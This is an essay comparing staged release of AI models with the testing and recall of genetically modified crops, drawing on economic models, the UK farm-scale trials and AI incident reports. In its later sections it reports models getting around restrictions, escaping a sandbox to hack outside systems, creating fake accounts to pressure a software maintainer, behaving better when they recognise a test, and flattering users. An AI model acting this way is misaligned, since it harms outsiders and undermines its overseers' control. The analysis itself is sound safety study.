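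That last point is true in that a lost harvest never comes back. But a government that refuses a crop this year can approve it next year, whereas it may not be able to retrieve a gene that has spread into wild beet. The hurdle rate exists because of this difference. Hanson's point about ignorance is harder to answer, and it resembles OpenAI's argument that some risks appear only in use.

### When only release provides the information

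The economist Joshua Gans built a model around that argument. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, imagines a planner, such as a government, who chooses how widely to release an AI system in each of two periods. The symbols are as follows:

- x is the scale of release in the first period, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody).
- b is the benefit of a full release in one period.
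- d is the damage a full release does in one period if the system is harmful, and it is larger than b.
- μ (mu) is the probability, as the planner sees it at the start, that the system is harmful.
- δ (delta) is the weight the planner gives to the second period compared with the first.

If the system is harmful, the planner discovers this by the end of the first period with probability x, the share of people it is released to. Releasing a harmful system to a tenth of people therefore gives a one-in-ten chance of finding the problem, and releasing it to everyone makes discovery certain. The planner never mistakes a safe system for a harmful one.

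Let b = 1, d = 3, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.35. If there were only one period, a full release would have an expected value of b − μd = 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so the planner should not release the system.

Now add the second period, and suppose the planner can withdraw the system. A full release loses 0.05 in the first period but reveals the truth. If the system is harmful, the planner withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. If it is safe, which has a probability of 0.65, the planner keeps it and gains 1. The total is

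b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b = −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.535

This is positive whenever μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is about 0.49 here. Without learning, the planner should release the system only if the chance of harm is below b/d, or 0.33. The prospect of learning therefore justifies releasing some systems that the planner expects to do more harm than good at first.

A smaller release would expose fewer people, but in this model it is worth less. Suppose the planner releases the system at scale x, sees no harm, and considers releasing it to everyone. The wider release has an expected value in the second period of b − μd + μx(d − b), or −0.05 + 0.7x, counting cases where an alarm stops it as zero. This is negative until x reaches about 7%, so after a first release below that scale the planner would stop even if nothing had gone wrong, and the release would have been pointless. Above 7%, the information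 gained from each increase in scale is worth more than the expected loss it adds, so the best choice is to release to everyone.

The answer is quite different if the planner can't withdraw the system. If harm comes to light, everyone who already has the system keeps it, and the damage to them continues. The total value becomes

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The x(1 − x) at the end shows the problem. A wider release is more likely to reveal the harm, but it leaves fewer people to protect once the planner knows. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best scale of release:

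x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

With these numbers it is 0.5 − 0.05/1.26, or about 46%.

| First-period release | Value if the planner can withdraw it | Value if the planner cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.003 | −0.005 |
| 46% | 0.222 | 0.088 |
| Everybody | 0.535 | −0.095 |

(Gans's 2024 conference draft prints slightly different formulas, with a minus sign in the denominator of the 0.49 threshold, for example, but they don't follow from the payoffs it sets out.)

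When a release is irreversible, the best number of people to release to depends heavily on the chance of harm. At a 30% chance, a planner who expects to learn nothing would release the system to everyone, but one who expects to learn should release it to only about 59% of people. Once the chance of harm passes roughly 37%, the best irreversible release drops from about two-fifths of people straight to nobody. Expecting to learn makes an optimistic planner release to fewer people, but it can lead a mildly pessimistic one to release to more. The journal version (Gans, 2025) keeps the general conclusion that learning by release favors faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

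A hosted model is fairly close to the reversible case, because its developer can switch it off. The economic model already includes the damage done before then. Open weights are closer to the irreversible case, and in one way they are worse, because a developer can't limit them to 46% of the world when anyone who has them can pass them on. If the planner in this example has to release to everybody or nobody, it should release to nobody.

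A developer can imitate a partial release by opening smaller versions of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or by hosting the model for a while before opening its weights. If hosting revealed all the same harms, the planner could get the 0.535 from the reversible column and then open the weights without fear of new harms. Hosting probably wouldn't reveal all of them, because users can strip the safety controls from open weights.

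*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a commentary for a general audience, recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. That advice fits the model's irreversible case better than its reversible case, where partial release is wasteful.

### How good a test has to be

Gans uses the term "lab learning" for information people can get without releasing the system. We can use this concept to ask how good a laboratory test must be before a developer should wait for its results.

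Suppose the planner spends the first period testing and then releases the system to everyone if it passes. With the numbers above, the tests would have to catch about 92% of harmful systems to do better than an immediate full release that the planner could reverse, but only about 21% to do better than the best irreversible release. Mediocre tests are therefore a good reason to delay opening a model's weights but a poor reason to delay releasing a hosted model. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations is a test of this kind, though nobody has measured what share of harmful models it would catch.

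These figures make the choice look starker than it is, because a developer can test a model and then release it gradually. They also apply only if a laboratory could find the harm. Gans doubts that it could when people change their behavior in response to AI. For instance, a chatbot may make students harder to assess and so discourage them from working, but over the years it may also give them new and more personal ways to learn. Laboratory tests would mostly reveal the direct effects.

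*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal *Economic Policy*, concludes that the case for a pause is a case for learning during it, and that if we can't do that, we have to push forward unless we are very worried. This is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a pause without saying what people would study in the meantime. The summary leaves out the other use of a pause, preparing for harms that we already expect.

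In Gans's model, preparation makes a release easier to justify but makes the information from it less valuable. Suppose better cyberdefenses reduced the damage a harmful system causes from 3 to 2.5. Then b − μd would rise to 0.125, so the planner could justify a release without counting the value of the information. That information would be worth less because there would be less damage to avoid.

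### If time alone is enough

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Gans because they assume learning by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, at the same pace whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has.

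Adoption should then be slow at first and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, and a 50% chance that a sector that has adopted the technology can't go back. The estimated chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

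If the new technology improves faster, the best path takes even longer, almost 60 years. One reason is the assumption that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them.

I wouldn't put much weight on the figures of 40 or 60 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman also urge caution about conclusions that depend so heavily on their assumptions. The most important assumption is that people learn just as fast without using the technology. The economists defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognize many potential misuses before adoption is widespread. That is plausible when some people are using the technology, but if nobody used AI, the absence of AI disasters would be weak evidence that it was safe. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge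 that people may learn about misuse from early adoption, and that this might justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

Their model is more convincing about companies. A company that bears only part of the harm will adopt the technology too early, and may adopt it first where it does the most damage. Pervasive disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. In Gans's example, a developer that received all of the benefit but bore only half of the damage would expect to gain 0.475 from a full release in the first period, so it would release the system even if it had nothing to learn. To outsiders, it would look the same as a developer releasing its model for the sake of safety.

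Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that developers may honestly believe their products are safer than the public thinks. Making developers pay for any harm wouldn't fully solve this, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay. They propose that a regulator decide whether a system needs a trial with a limited group of users, and use the results to decide whether the developer may release it widely.

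### A speed limit

In practice, people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. It learns from each increase in scale and from the passage of time. A regulator also learns, but knows no more than the company and possibly much less. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it captures more of the gains if things go well or because it bears less of the harm if they go badly.

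The regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an adaptive speed limit has the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that it does best for society under the least favorable combination of company knowledge and motives. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, caps the current period at that level, and revises the cap as it learns more. The company may do as it likes below the cap.

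In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, and no policy can do better than having the regulator choose the scale directly. So the proof only has to show that the cap never does worse than that. The cap could do worse only if the company harmed society by staying below it. But a company more willing than society to take risks will stay below the cap only when it has good reason to, such as bad news that the regulator hasn't seen or the chance of bad news soon, and society benefits from that caution too.

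They also proved that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always want to stick to later, assuming that scale comes in a finite number of steps. This matters because a company has less reason to obey a rule that it expects the regulator to abandon. The same economists had earlier reached a similar result for learning by release alone, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024).

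The theorem's guarantee covers only the worst case, so a regulator who understood a company well might do better on average with a more tailored policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. To set one, a regulator would need to estimate the benefits and dangers at each scale, be able to measure scale, and have the power to enforce a limit. For a crop, scale could be the number of hectares. For an AI model, it could be the number of users or the model's capability, and these could call for very different caps.

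The assumption that a technology never scales back down fits escaped genes and open weights. It fits hosted models less well, and for them the cap may be stricter than necessary.

### Late, hidden and unlimited harm

Gans's case for releasing in order to learn requires harm to appear quickly. In his model, a full release of a harmful system always reveals the problem by the end of the first period. If the harm is slow to appear, a release may not reveal it in time. With the same numbers as before, a reversible full release is still worthwhile if the chance of revealing the harm in time is at least 15%, while an irreversible release needs a chance of at least 43%. Slow harm is therefore a much more serious objection to opening an AI model's weights than to hosting the model, although Gans's analysis covers only two periods and so leaves out any later damage.

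Guerreiro and colleagues allow short-run and long-run harm to differ, but assume that the difference averages zero. A trial in their model is as likely to make a system look too dangerous as too safe. If harm builds up slowly, however, trials would tend to make systems look safer than they are. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not make this assumption. In their model, some side effects may appear only after a technology has been in wide use for a long time, so a long small trial and a short large one would both miss them.

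The models also differ in how much a small release can reveal. Gans assumes that the chance of discovery is proportional to the scale of the release. Guerreiro and colleagues use a more flexible formula, (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of people in the trial, κ is the number that would make discovery certain, and α is between zero and one. When α is close to one, the chance is nearly proportional to the size of the trial, as in Gans's model. When α is close to zero, even a tiny trial is almost certain to reveal the harm. In Gans's example, a tiny trial that was certain to reveal any harm would be worth about 0.585, even if nobody could reverse it, compared with 0.088 for the best irreversible release in the table.

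A trial with a small share of a popular chatbot's users may be enough to reveal harms that affect users one at a time, such as dangerous medical advice, but could miss those that depend on many people using a system at once, such as a flood of misinformation. Crop scientists had the same problem. Most of the studies of gene transfer and other side effects that Demont and colleagues reviewed suggested that field trials could not predict what would happen once farmers grew herbicide-tolerant crops outside controlled experiments.

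Finally, the damage has to be limited. In the reversible version of Gans's example, where the damage is three times the benefit, a full release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 49%. The chance would have to be below 1.9% if the damage were 100 times the benefit, and below 0.2% if it were 1,000 times. Withdrawing the system doesn't undo the damage from the first period.

Gans mainly considers harms like lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which have precedents in earlier waves of computing. Both his model and Acemoglu and Lensman's treat a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a guaranteed small loss with the same average, and many people would disagree. If the possible harm is a catastrophe that leaves no second period, the information from the release is worthless in the case where the planner needs it, because no later decision remains for it to improve.

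## Releasing in steps: field trials and limited access

A small first release limits how many people a technology can harm while its makers learn about it. This protects people only if the makers are prepared to stop when the results are bad. European law on engineered organisms requires this, and OpenAI now organizes its releases similarly.

### The step-by-step principle

The European Union's main law on releasing engineered organisms, *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), sets out a "step by step" principle in its preamble. Developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, taking each step only if the earlier ones indicate that it would be safe for people and the environment. Before a product goes on sale, they must also have tested it satisfactorily in the field, in ecosystems that its use could affect.

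A company that planted one hectare this year, ten the next and a thousand the year after, regardless of what it found, would be releasing its crop gradually. But it would not be following this principle, because no result could stop it from moving to the next step.

The directive defines "placing on the market" as making an organism available to third parties, whether or not they pay. If the same definition applied to AI, posting a model's weights for free download would count as placing it on the market, the last step of release, just as selling access would.

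### From greenhouse to market

A genetically modified crop usually starts in a laboratory and a greenhouse, where researchers can check whether the new gene works and whether the plant grows normally. They can also feed its leaves or pollen to caged insects. Because they control the conditions, they can trace an effect to its cause, but they can't tell how often an insect would encounter the plant outdoors.

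The next step is a trial on an isolated plot. *Arthropods dataset from different genetically modified maize events* describes one near Budapest, where researchers in 2007 planted engineered and ordinary maize in squares 25 meters on a side. The surrounding land was mostly peach and apricot orchards, which reduced the risk of cross-pollination. Researchers can use a plot like this to learn how the plants cope with real weather and which insects live on them. But because the plot is isolated, they can't learn how much pollen would reach a neighbor's crop.

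Larger trials are more like real farming. In *Risk Assessment of Genetically Engineered Maize Resistant to Diabrotica spp*, Czech researchers divided a 14-hectare field into 25 plots and studied the insects and other arthropods on them from 2009 to 2011. They compared the engineered maize with a nearly identical variety grown with and without a soil insecticide. The treated plots matter because a farmer who didn't plant pest-resistant maize might well use insecticide instead. Three seasons of data also make it easier to tell the crop's effects from those of one wet summer.

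In a field trial, researchers choose the site and supervise the work. Once a crop goes on sale, thousands of farmers grow it in their own ways, year after year and next to one another. Some effects, such as pests becoming resistant across a region, may not appear until then.

### The Farm Scale Evaluations

Britain added a large extra step just before commercial growing. By the late 1990s, several crops engineered to tolerate herbicides had cleared most of the regulatory hurdles there. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried about their effect on farmland wildlife, and in 1998 ministers agreed to trials on working farms.

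The ecologist G. R. Squire recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that earlier experiments on small plots all pointed to very small or negligible effects from the engineered trait itself. The concern was about the herbicide. A farmer can spray a broad-spectrum herbicide on a tolerant crop while it is growing and kill larger weeds that other products miss. Those weeds feed insects, and both feed birds. The researchers therefore had to compare two ways of farming, which they couldn't do by studying the plants alone.

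The researchers split each field in half. The farmer grew a conventional variety in the usual way on one half and the engineered variety on the other, using the herbicide as its maker recommended. The halves had the same weather and similar soil, so a consistent difference between them across many fields would probably come from the crop and its herbicide. Before starting, the team calculated from older data that they would need 60 to 75 fields for each crop to detect an effect above the natural variation between farms.

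*Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reuses the data, gives a total of 266 fields, including 65 of winter oilseed rape. Other papers give slightly lower totals. The trial researchers sampled weeds and invertebrates at fixed points along lines running 32 meters into the crop, and collected insects from the weeds and soil with a suction device. They published the results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003 and those for winter oilseed rape later.

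| Spring-sown crop | Fields | Engineered half compared with conventional half | UK government's decision, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Worse for weeds and the insects that depend on them | Oppose growing it as in the trials |
| Oilseed rape | 67 | Worse for weeds and the insects that depend on them | Oppose growing it as in the trials |
| Maize | 68 | Better for many groups of wildlife | Accept in principle, with conditions |

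Squire attributes the difference to the timing and strength of the herbicides. In conventional beet and rape, farmers sprayed mostly around sowing time, so weeds that came up later could grow and set seed. The herbicides used on the engineered crops killed these later weeds too. But farmers treated conventional maize with triazines, a group of herbicides that killed more weeds than the engineered system did.

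The effects passed from the weeds to the animals that ate them, and then to those animals' predators. But these effects were fairly small compared with the differences between crops. *Responses of plants and invertebrate trophic groups to contrasting herbicide regimes* (2003) found that the numbers of some invertebrate groups differed up to tenfold between crop species. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the best and worst crops for the environment in the trials were both conventional.

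The trials gave fairly clear answers about each crop, though they did not settle whether engineered crops as a whole were better or worse for the environment, as Times Higher Education's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) reported. The engineered beet and rape failed this step. In January 2004 the government's advisory committee on releases concluded that growing them as in the trials would harm populations of farmland weeds, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004).

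The maize result was more controversial. In Parliament, the opposition's John Whittingdale called the comparison wholly invalid (Hansard, 2004). The conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, a triazine herbicide that the EU was phasing out, so the engineered maize had outperformed a farming method that would soon disappear. Beckett replied that independent scientists had examined this problem in the journal *Nature* and found that it didn't invalidate the result. But Squire, who had worked on the trials, wrote that further study was needed to determine whether the advantage would last without triazines.

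Beckett seems to have taken the objection seriously too. She wanted farmers to grow the maize only as it was grown in the trials, or in another way that wouldn't harm the environment. She also wanted the company to monitor changes in herbicide use on conventional maize. Three weeks later, Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) reported that Bayer had abandoned the variety because, the company said, the government's constraints made it uneconomic.

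The trials are strong evidence for testing in steps, because they revealed a problem in two crops that the plot experiments had not shown. They were also slow. The first results came four and a half years after work began in April 1999, and the one crop that passed never reached British farmers.

### The monarch butterfly

Small experiments can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. In 1999, a few years after Bt maize went on sale in the United States, John Losey and colleagues dusted milkweed leaves with Bt maize pollen and fed the leaves to monarch butterfly caterpillars, which eat only milkweed. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* reports that after four days, the caterpillars' survival rate was almost half that of the comparison group. The result received enormous publicity.

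The risk to monarchs was partly foreseeable, because Bt maize is designed to kill caterpillars and monarchs belong to the same order of insects as the pests it targets. US regulators had considered such side effects but had concentrated on endangered species such as the Karner blue butterfly.

The experiment showed that the pollen could harm monarchs, but to estimate how many were harmed, scientists also had to find out how many caterpillars ate a dangerous dose in the wild. Industry and regulators organized joint research, and Mark Sears and colleagues combined the results in a 2001 risk assessment.

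Milkweed leaves inside maize fields carried an average of about 171 grains of pollen per square centimeter, compared with about 14 on leaves two meters outside. The pollen of most commercial Bt varieties contained too little of the protein to cause acute harm at any density caterpillars would meet in the field. Many caterpillars also fed when the maize wasn't shedding pollen, or on milkweed far from any maize, and Bt varieties covered only 19% of the maize area. The scientists concluded that the effect on monarch populations was negligible.

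One variety, known as Event 176, did consistently harm the caterpillars, but it accounted for less than 2% of the maize planted and was leaving the market. So the good result depended partly on farmers preferring other varieties, for reasons unrelated to butterflies. If Event 176 had been the bestseller, the field research might have confirmed the alarm several years after the crop went on sale.

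European regulators have yet to settle a version of this question. *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* explains that, according to mathematical models, pollen from the Bt maize grown in Europe could endanger butterflies and moths that are extremely sensitive to its Bt protein. Nobody has identified such a species, but few species other than pests have been tested. The European Food Safety Authority calls the risk hypothetical and recommends keeping the maize 20 meters from protected habitats where sensitive species might live.

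AI developers also need to distinguish what can happen from how often it does. A difficult prompt that makes a model misbehave shows that the behavior is possible, as the dusted leaf did for harm from pollen. OpenAI's replays of ordinary conversations are closer to the pollen counts, because they help estimate how often misbehavior occurs in normal use.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. This is close to the EU's principle, although OpenAI conducts the reviews itself.

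During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what the model can reach. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors everything they do. It relies on containment because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm.

Next, staff use the model for real work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before this step, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor the model, partly by replaying records of earlier work by its coding agents. It also installs filters to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

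Releasing a model externally gives far more people access to it, including some who want to do harm. Before release, OpenAI runs further tests, with outside testers for its most capable models, and re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during staff use. After release, it also searches for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show.

Containment weakens at each stage, as it does for a crop, but scale doesn't always increase. A greenhouse rarely holds more plants than the fields that come after it, whereas OpenAI says research can involve larger groups of agents working together than a public release does. It once set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. The number of users is also a poor measure of the danger, because a few hundred employees can give a model access to systems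 that millions of customers could not.

OpenAI can also limit an outside release to people it has vetted, as it does by offering Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to screened researchers. This makes sense when the same ability could help a biologist find a drug or help someone else make a weapon. But it also limits what OpenAI can learn, because screened biologists can discover that the model makes mistakes in their field but are unlikely to show how a criminal would use it. A good result with them therefore supports admitting more screened biologists much more strongly than it supports admitting everybody. The British trials had a similar limit, since they tested the herbicides only when used as the manufacturers recommended.

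### What staff use revealed in July 2026

OpenAI's clearest example of a step that worked is the limited use by its staff of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the model, which had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, had misbehaved during this use in ways the company's tests had not caught.

Most of the trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models generally stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It sometimes took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together did something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's controls had mostly judged one action at a time, so they were badly suited to catching such a series.

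OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause the task for the user to check. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

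This supports the argument for limited release, because real work exposed failures that tests had missed, and few people were using the model at the time. It is weaker evidence that the corrected model was safe. The replays came from situations where OpenAI already knew the model had failed, so they could show that OpenAI had fixed those failures but not that it had found all the others.

Some of the consequences also reached people outside the company. During one internal test, the model posted its results for a public programming contest on the contest's website, even though it had been told to share them only with staff. The information was harmless, but OpenAI couldn't take it back. Although OpenAI quickly closed the entry, other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

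### Harms that appear only at scale

A small trial can miss failures that are rare per task but would happen often in wide use. Suppose staff give a model 100,000 tasks and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls below 5% only when p is more than about 3 in 100,000. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than that. But if the public gives the model 10 million similar tasks a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean about 300 serious failures a day.

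The British team did this kind of calculation in advance to decide how many fields it needed. An AI developer could likewise choose the highest failure rate it would accept, then calculate how many tasks it would take to rule out a higher one. For the rarest and worst failures, it may need more tasks than its staff could supply.

A larger trial would not reveal every harm. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* reports that each field in the British study was in the trial for one cropping year. Even hundreds of fields could not have revealed herbicide resistance that took many seasons to develop. Whittingdale told Parliament that farmers in North America had needed more herbicide over time as weeds became resistant, and argued that the trials should have been longer.

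Squire also pointed out that the overall effect on wildlife would depend on which crops farmers grew in other years, the surrounding landscape and how farming changed in response. Supporters of the technology said farmers could compensate for the lost weeds elsewhere. Squire doubted they would do this voluntarily, and thought no experiment could settle the matter. Similarly, a company can learn from staff use how a coding agent treats its own software, but not what happens when most companies rely on similar agents and attackers have had a year to study them.

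### Trials that leak

Testing in steps also assumes that a failed trial can be contained. The British trials did not fully contain engineered oilseed rape, because its seed survives in the soil. In 2003 the scientists advised that if farmers sowed rape only two years after the engineered crop, they could not be sure that the harvest would contain less than about 1% engineered material. Meeting the 0.5% limit that the EU was considering would require fewer than one stray plant per two square meters. The government asked farmers not to sow rape on the former trial fields that year.

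Contaminated seed also caused trouble. Some of the conventional oilseed rape contained a little engineered seed, and routine tests found an unwanted antibiotic-resistance gene in some of the engineered seed. Squire considered the ecological effects very minor and saw no reason to stop the study. A leak could matter far more with other organisms. A gene drive can spread through a wild population, so even a small trial may amount to a full release.

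AI developers had more serious leaks in 2026. In July, during one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and tightened its requirements for training, testing and release.

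The same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed data leaving one of its testing systems. It reviewed 122 attempts by several models at the same hacking exercise. In 10 of them, an agent had taken unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Nine of the 10 were among the 43 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

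AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. One reason to test this way is that a model without tools or with its filters on may look less capable than it is. But making a test of a dangerous ability more realistic also lets the model do more harm during the test.

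Greenhouse testing is normally the safest step for a crop. For an AI model, the research stage may be the most dangerous if containment fails, because the model may not have finished its safety training and its developers know least about it then. Unlike pollen, which escapes by chance, an agent solving a hacking exercise is looking for gaps, so its sandbox has to withstand the same hacking ability that the test measures.

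Monitoring can limit the damage. In September another OpenAI model gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work still took two and a half hours.

### When the model recognizes the test

Unlike a crop, a model can recognize a test and behave better than it would in use, so it may pass a step it should have failed. The AISI incident shows another danger, that a model may treat real people as part of an exercise.

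Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why the model had attacked outsiders. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But this mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

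This makes test results hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat misbehavior in a simulation as important evidence of a failure of alignment, even if the model wrote that nothing was real. Their advice seems sensible, since the model in the July incident reasoned in much the same way about a real person.

Good results are also hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better in the recreated exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognized the test. Better training may justify the next step, but if the models recognized the test, the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a real software maintainer. Limited staff use avoids part of this problem because the model does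 real work instead of a test, but it can also do real harm.

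## Taking a release back: hosted models, crop recalls and released weights

Some failures get past every trial, and someone then has to take the release back. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment depends on correcting the harm a release does, so it assumes that this is possible. People have withdrawn one version of a chatbot almost completely, contaminated maize and rice slowly and expensively, and a golf-course grass in Oregon hardly at all. Open weights are most similar to the grass in how hard they are to take back.

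### Five days in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

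OpenAI had tested the update in its usual way. The automated test results were generally good, but none of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the test results and user feedback.

The small trial was a staged release. It failed because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up clicks, which had probably helped push the model toward flattery. A larger trial would not have fixed this, because a flattering model does well when the test is whether people like it, just as a Bt crop would do well in a trial that counted only dead caterpillars.

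After two days of watching wider use and feedback, OpenAI knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

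OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version and could reach every computer that ran the new one. It also helped that ordinary users could notice the fault. An update that made the model slightly worse at spotting dangerous drug combinations might have stayed in place for months.

The episode gives limited support to OpenAI's claim that use reveals what tests miss. The company already knew about sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but it hadn't included their work in its launch checks. The release therefore exposed a gap in the company's procedures more than a risk that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI said afterwards that it would make this work part of the checks.

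Restoring the old model also didn't undo the effects of the new one's advice. Someone who had quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged it would still have been unemployed after the old model returned. In its account, OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people took bad advice or mention trying to find them. The developer of a hosted model often has a record of conversations, so it could search for any in which the faulty version encouraged something dangerous and warn the users, though some would object to the company reading their chats.

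### When users won't let a model go

OpenAI reversed the update in days, but retiring GPT-4o itself has taken well over a year. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most people's ChatGPT accounts. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Some users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

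*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of the protesters' posts from that August. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai argues that OpenAI turned private complaints into a campaign by giving users no choice, but the data can show only that posts about lost choice were more likely than others to mention users' rights. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they don't show how common these feelings were.

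OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered much of what people had liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Protesters replied that free users couldn't choose it, and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. In February, about thirty protesters held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. By October their main petition had almost 24,000 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

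Software developers could still use older versions of GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI plans to shut down the last general-purpose versions on January 14, 2027, more than 17 months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT. The delay gives customers time to adapt their software. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, or less if safety requires it, although it gave three months' notice for these versions.

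None of this was technically difficult, but the model was hard to withdraw because people had come to depend on it. Dependence takes time to build, so few people defended a four-day-old update, while thousands defended a model they had used for over a year. In Gans's reversible case, the planner can withdraw a harmful system without loss, which becomes less realistic the longer people have used the system.

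*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety problem in itself. This can happen even if the model has no goal of surviving. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven lawsuits that November accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位. If the accusations are true, the kind of conversation that harmed some users may also have made others the model's most loyal defenders.

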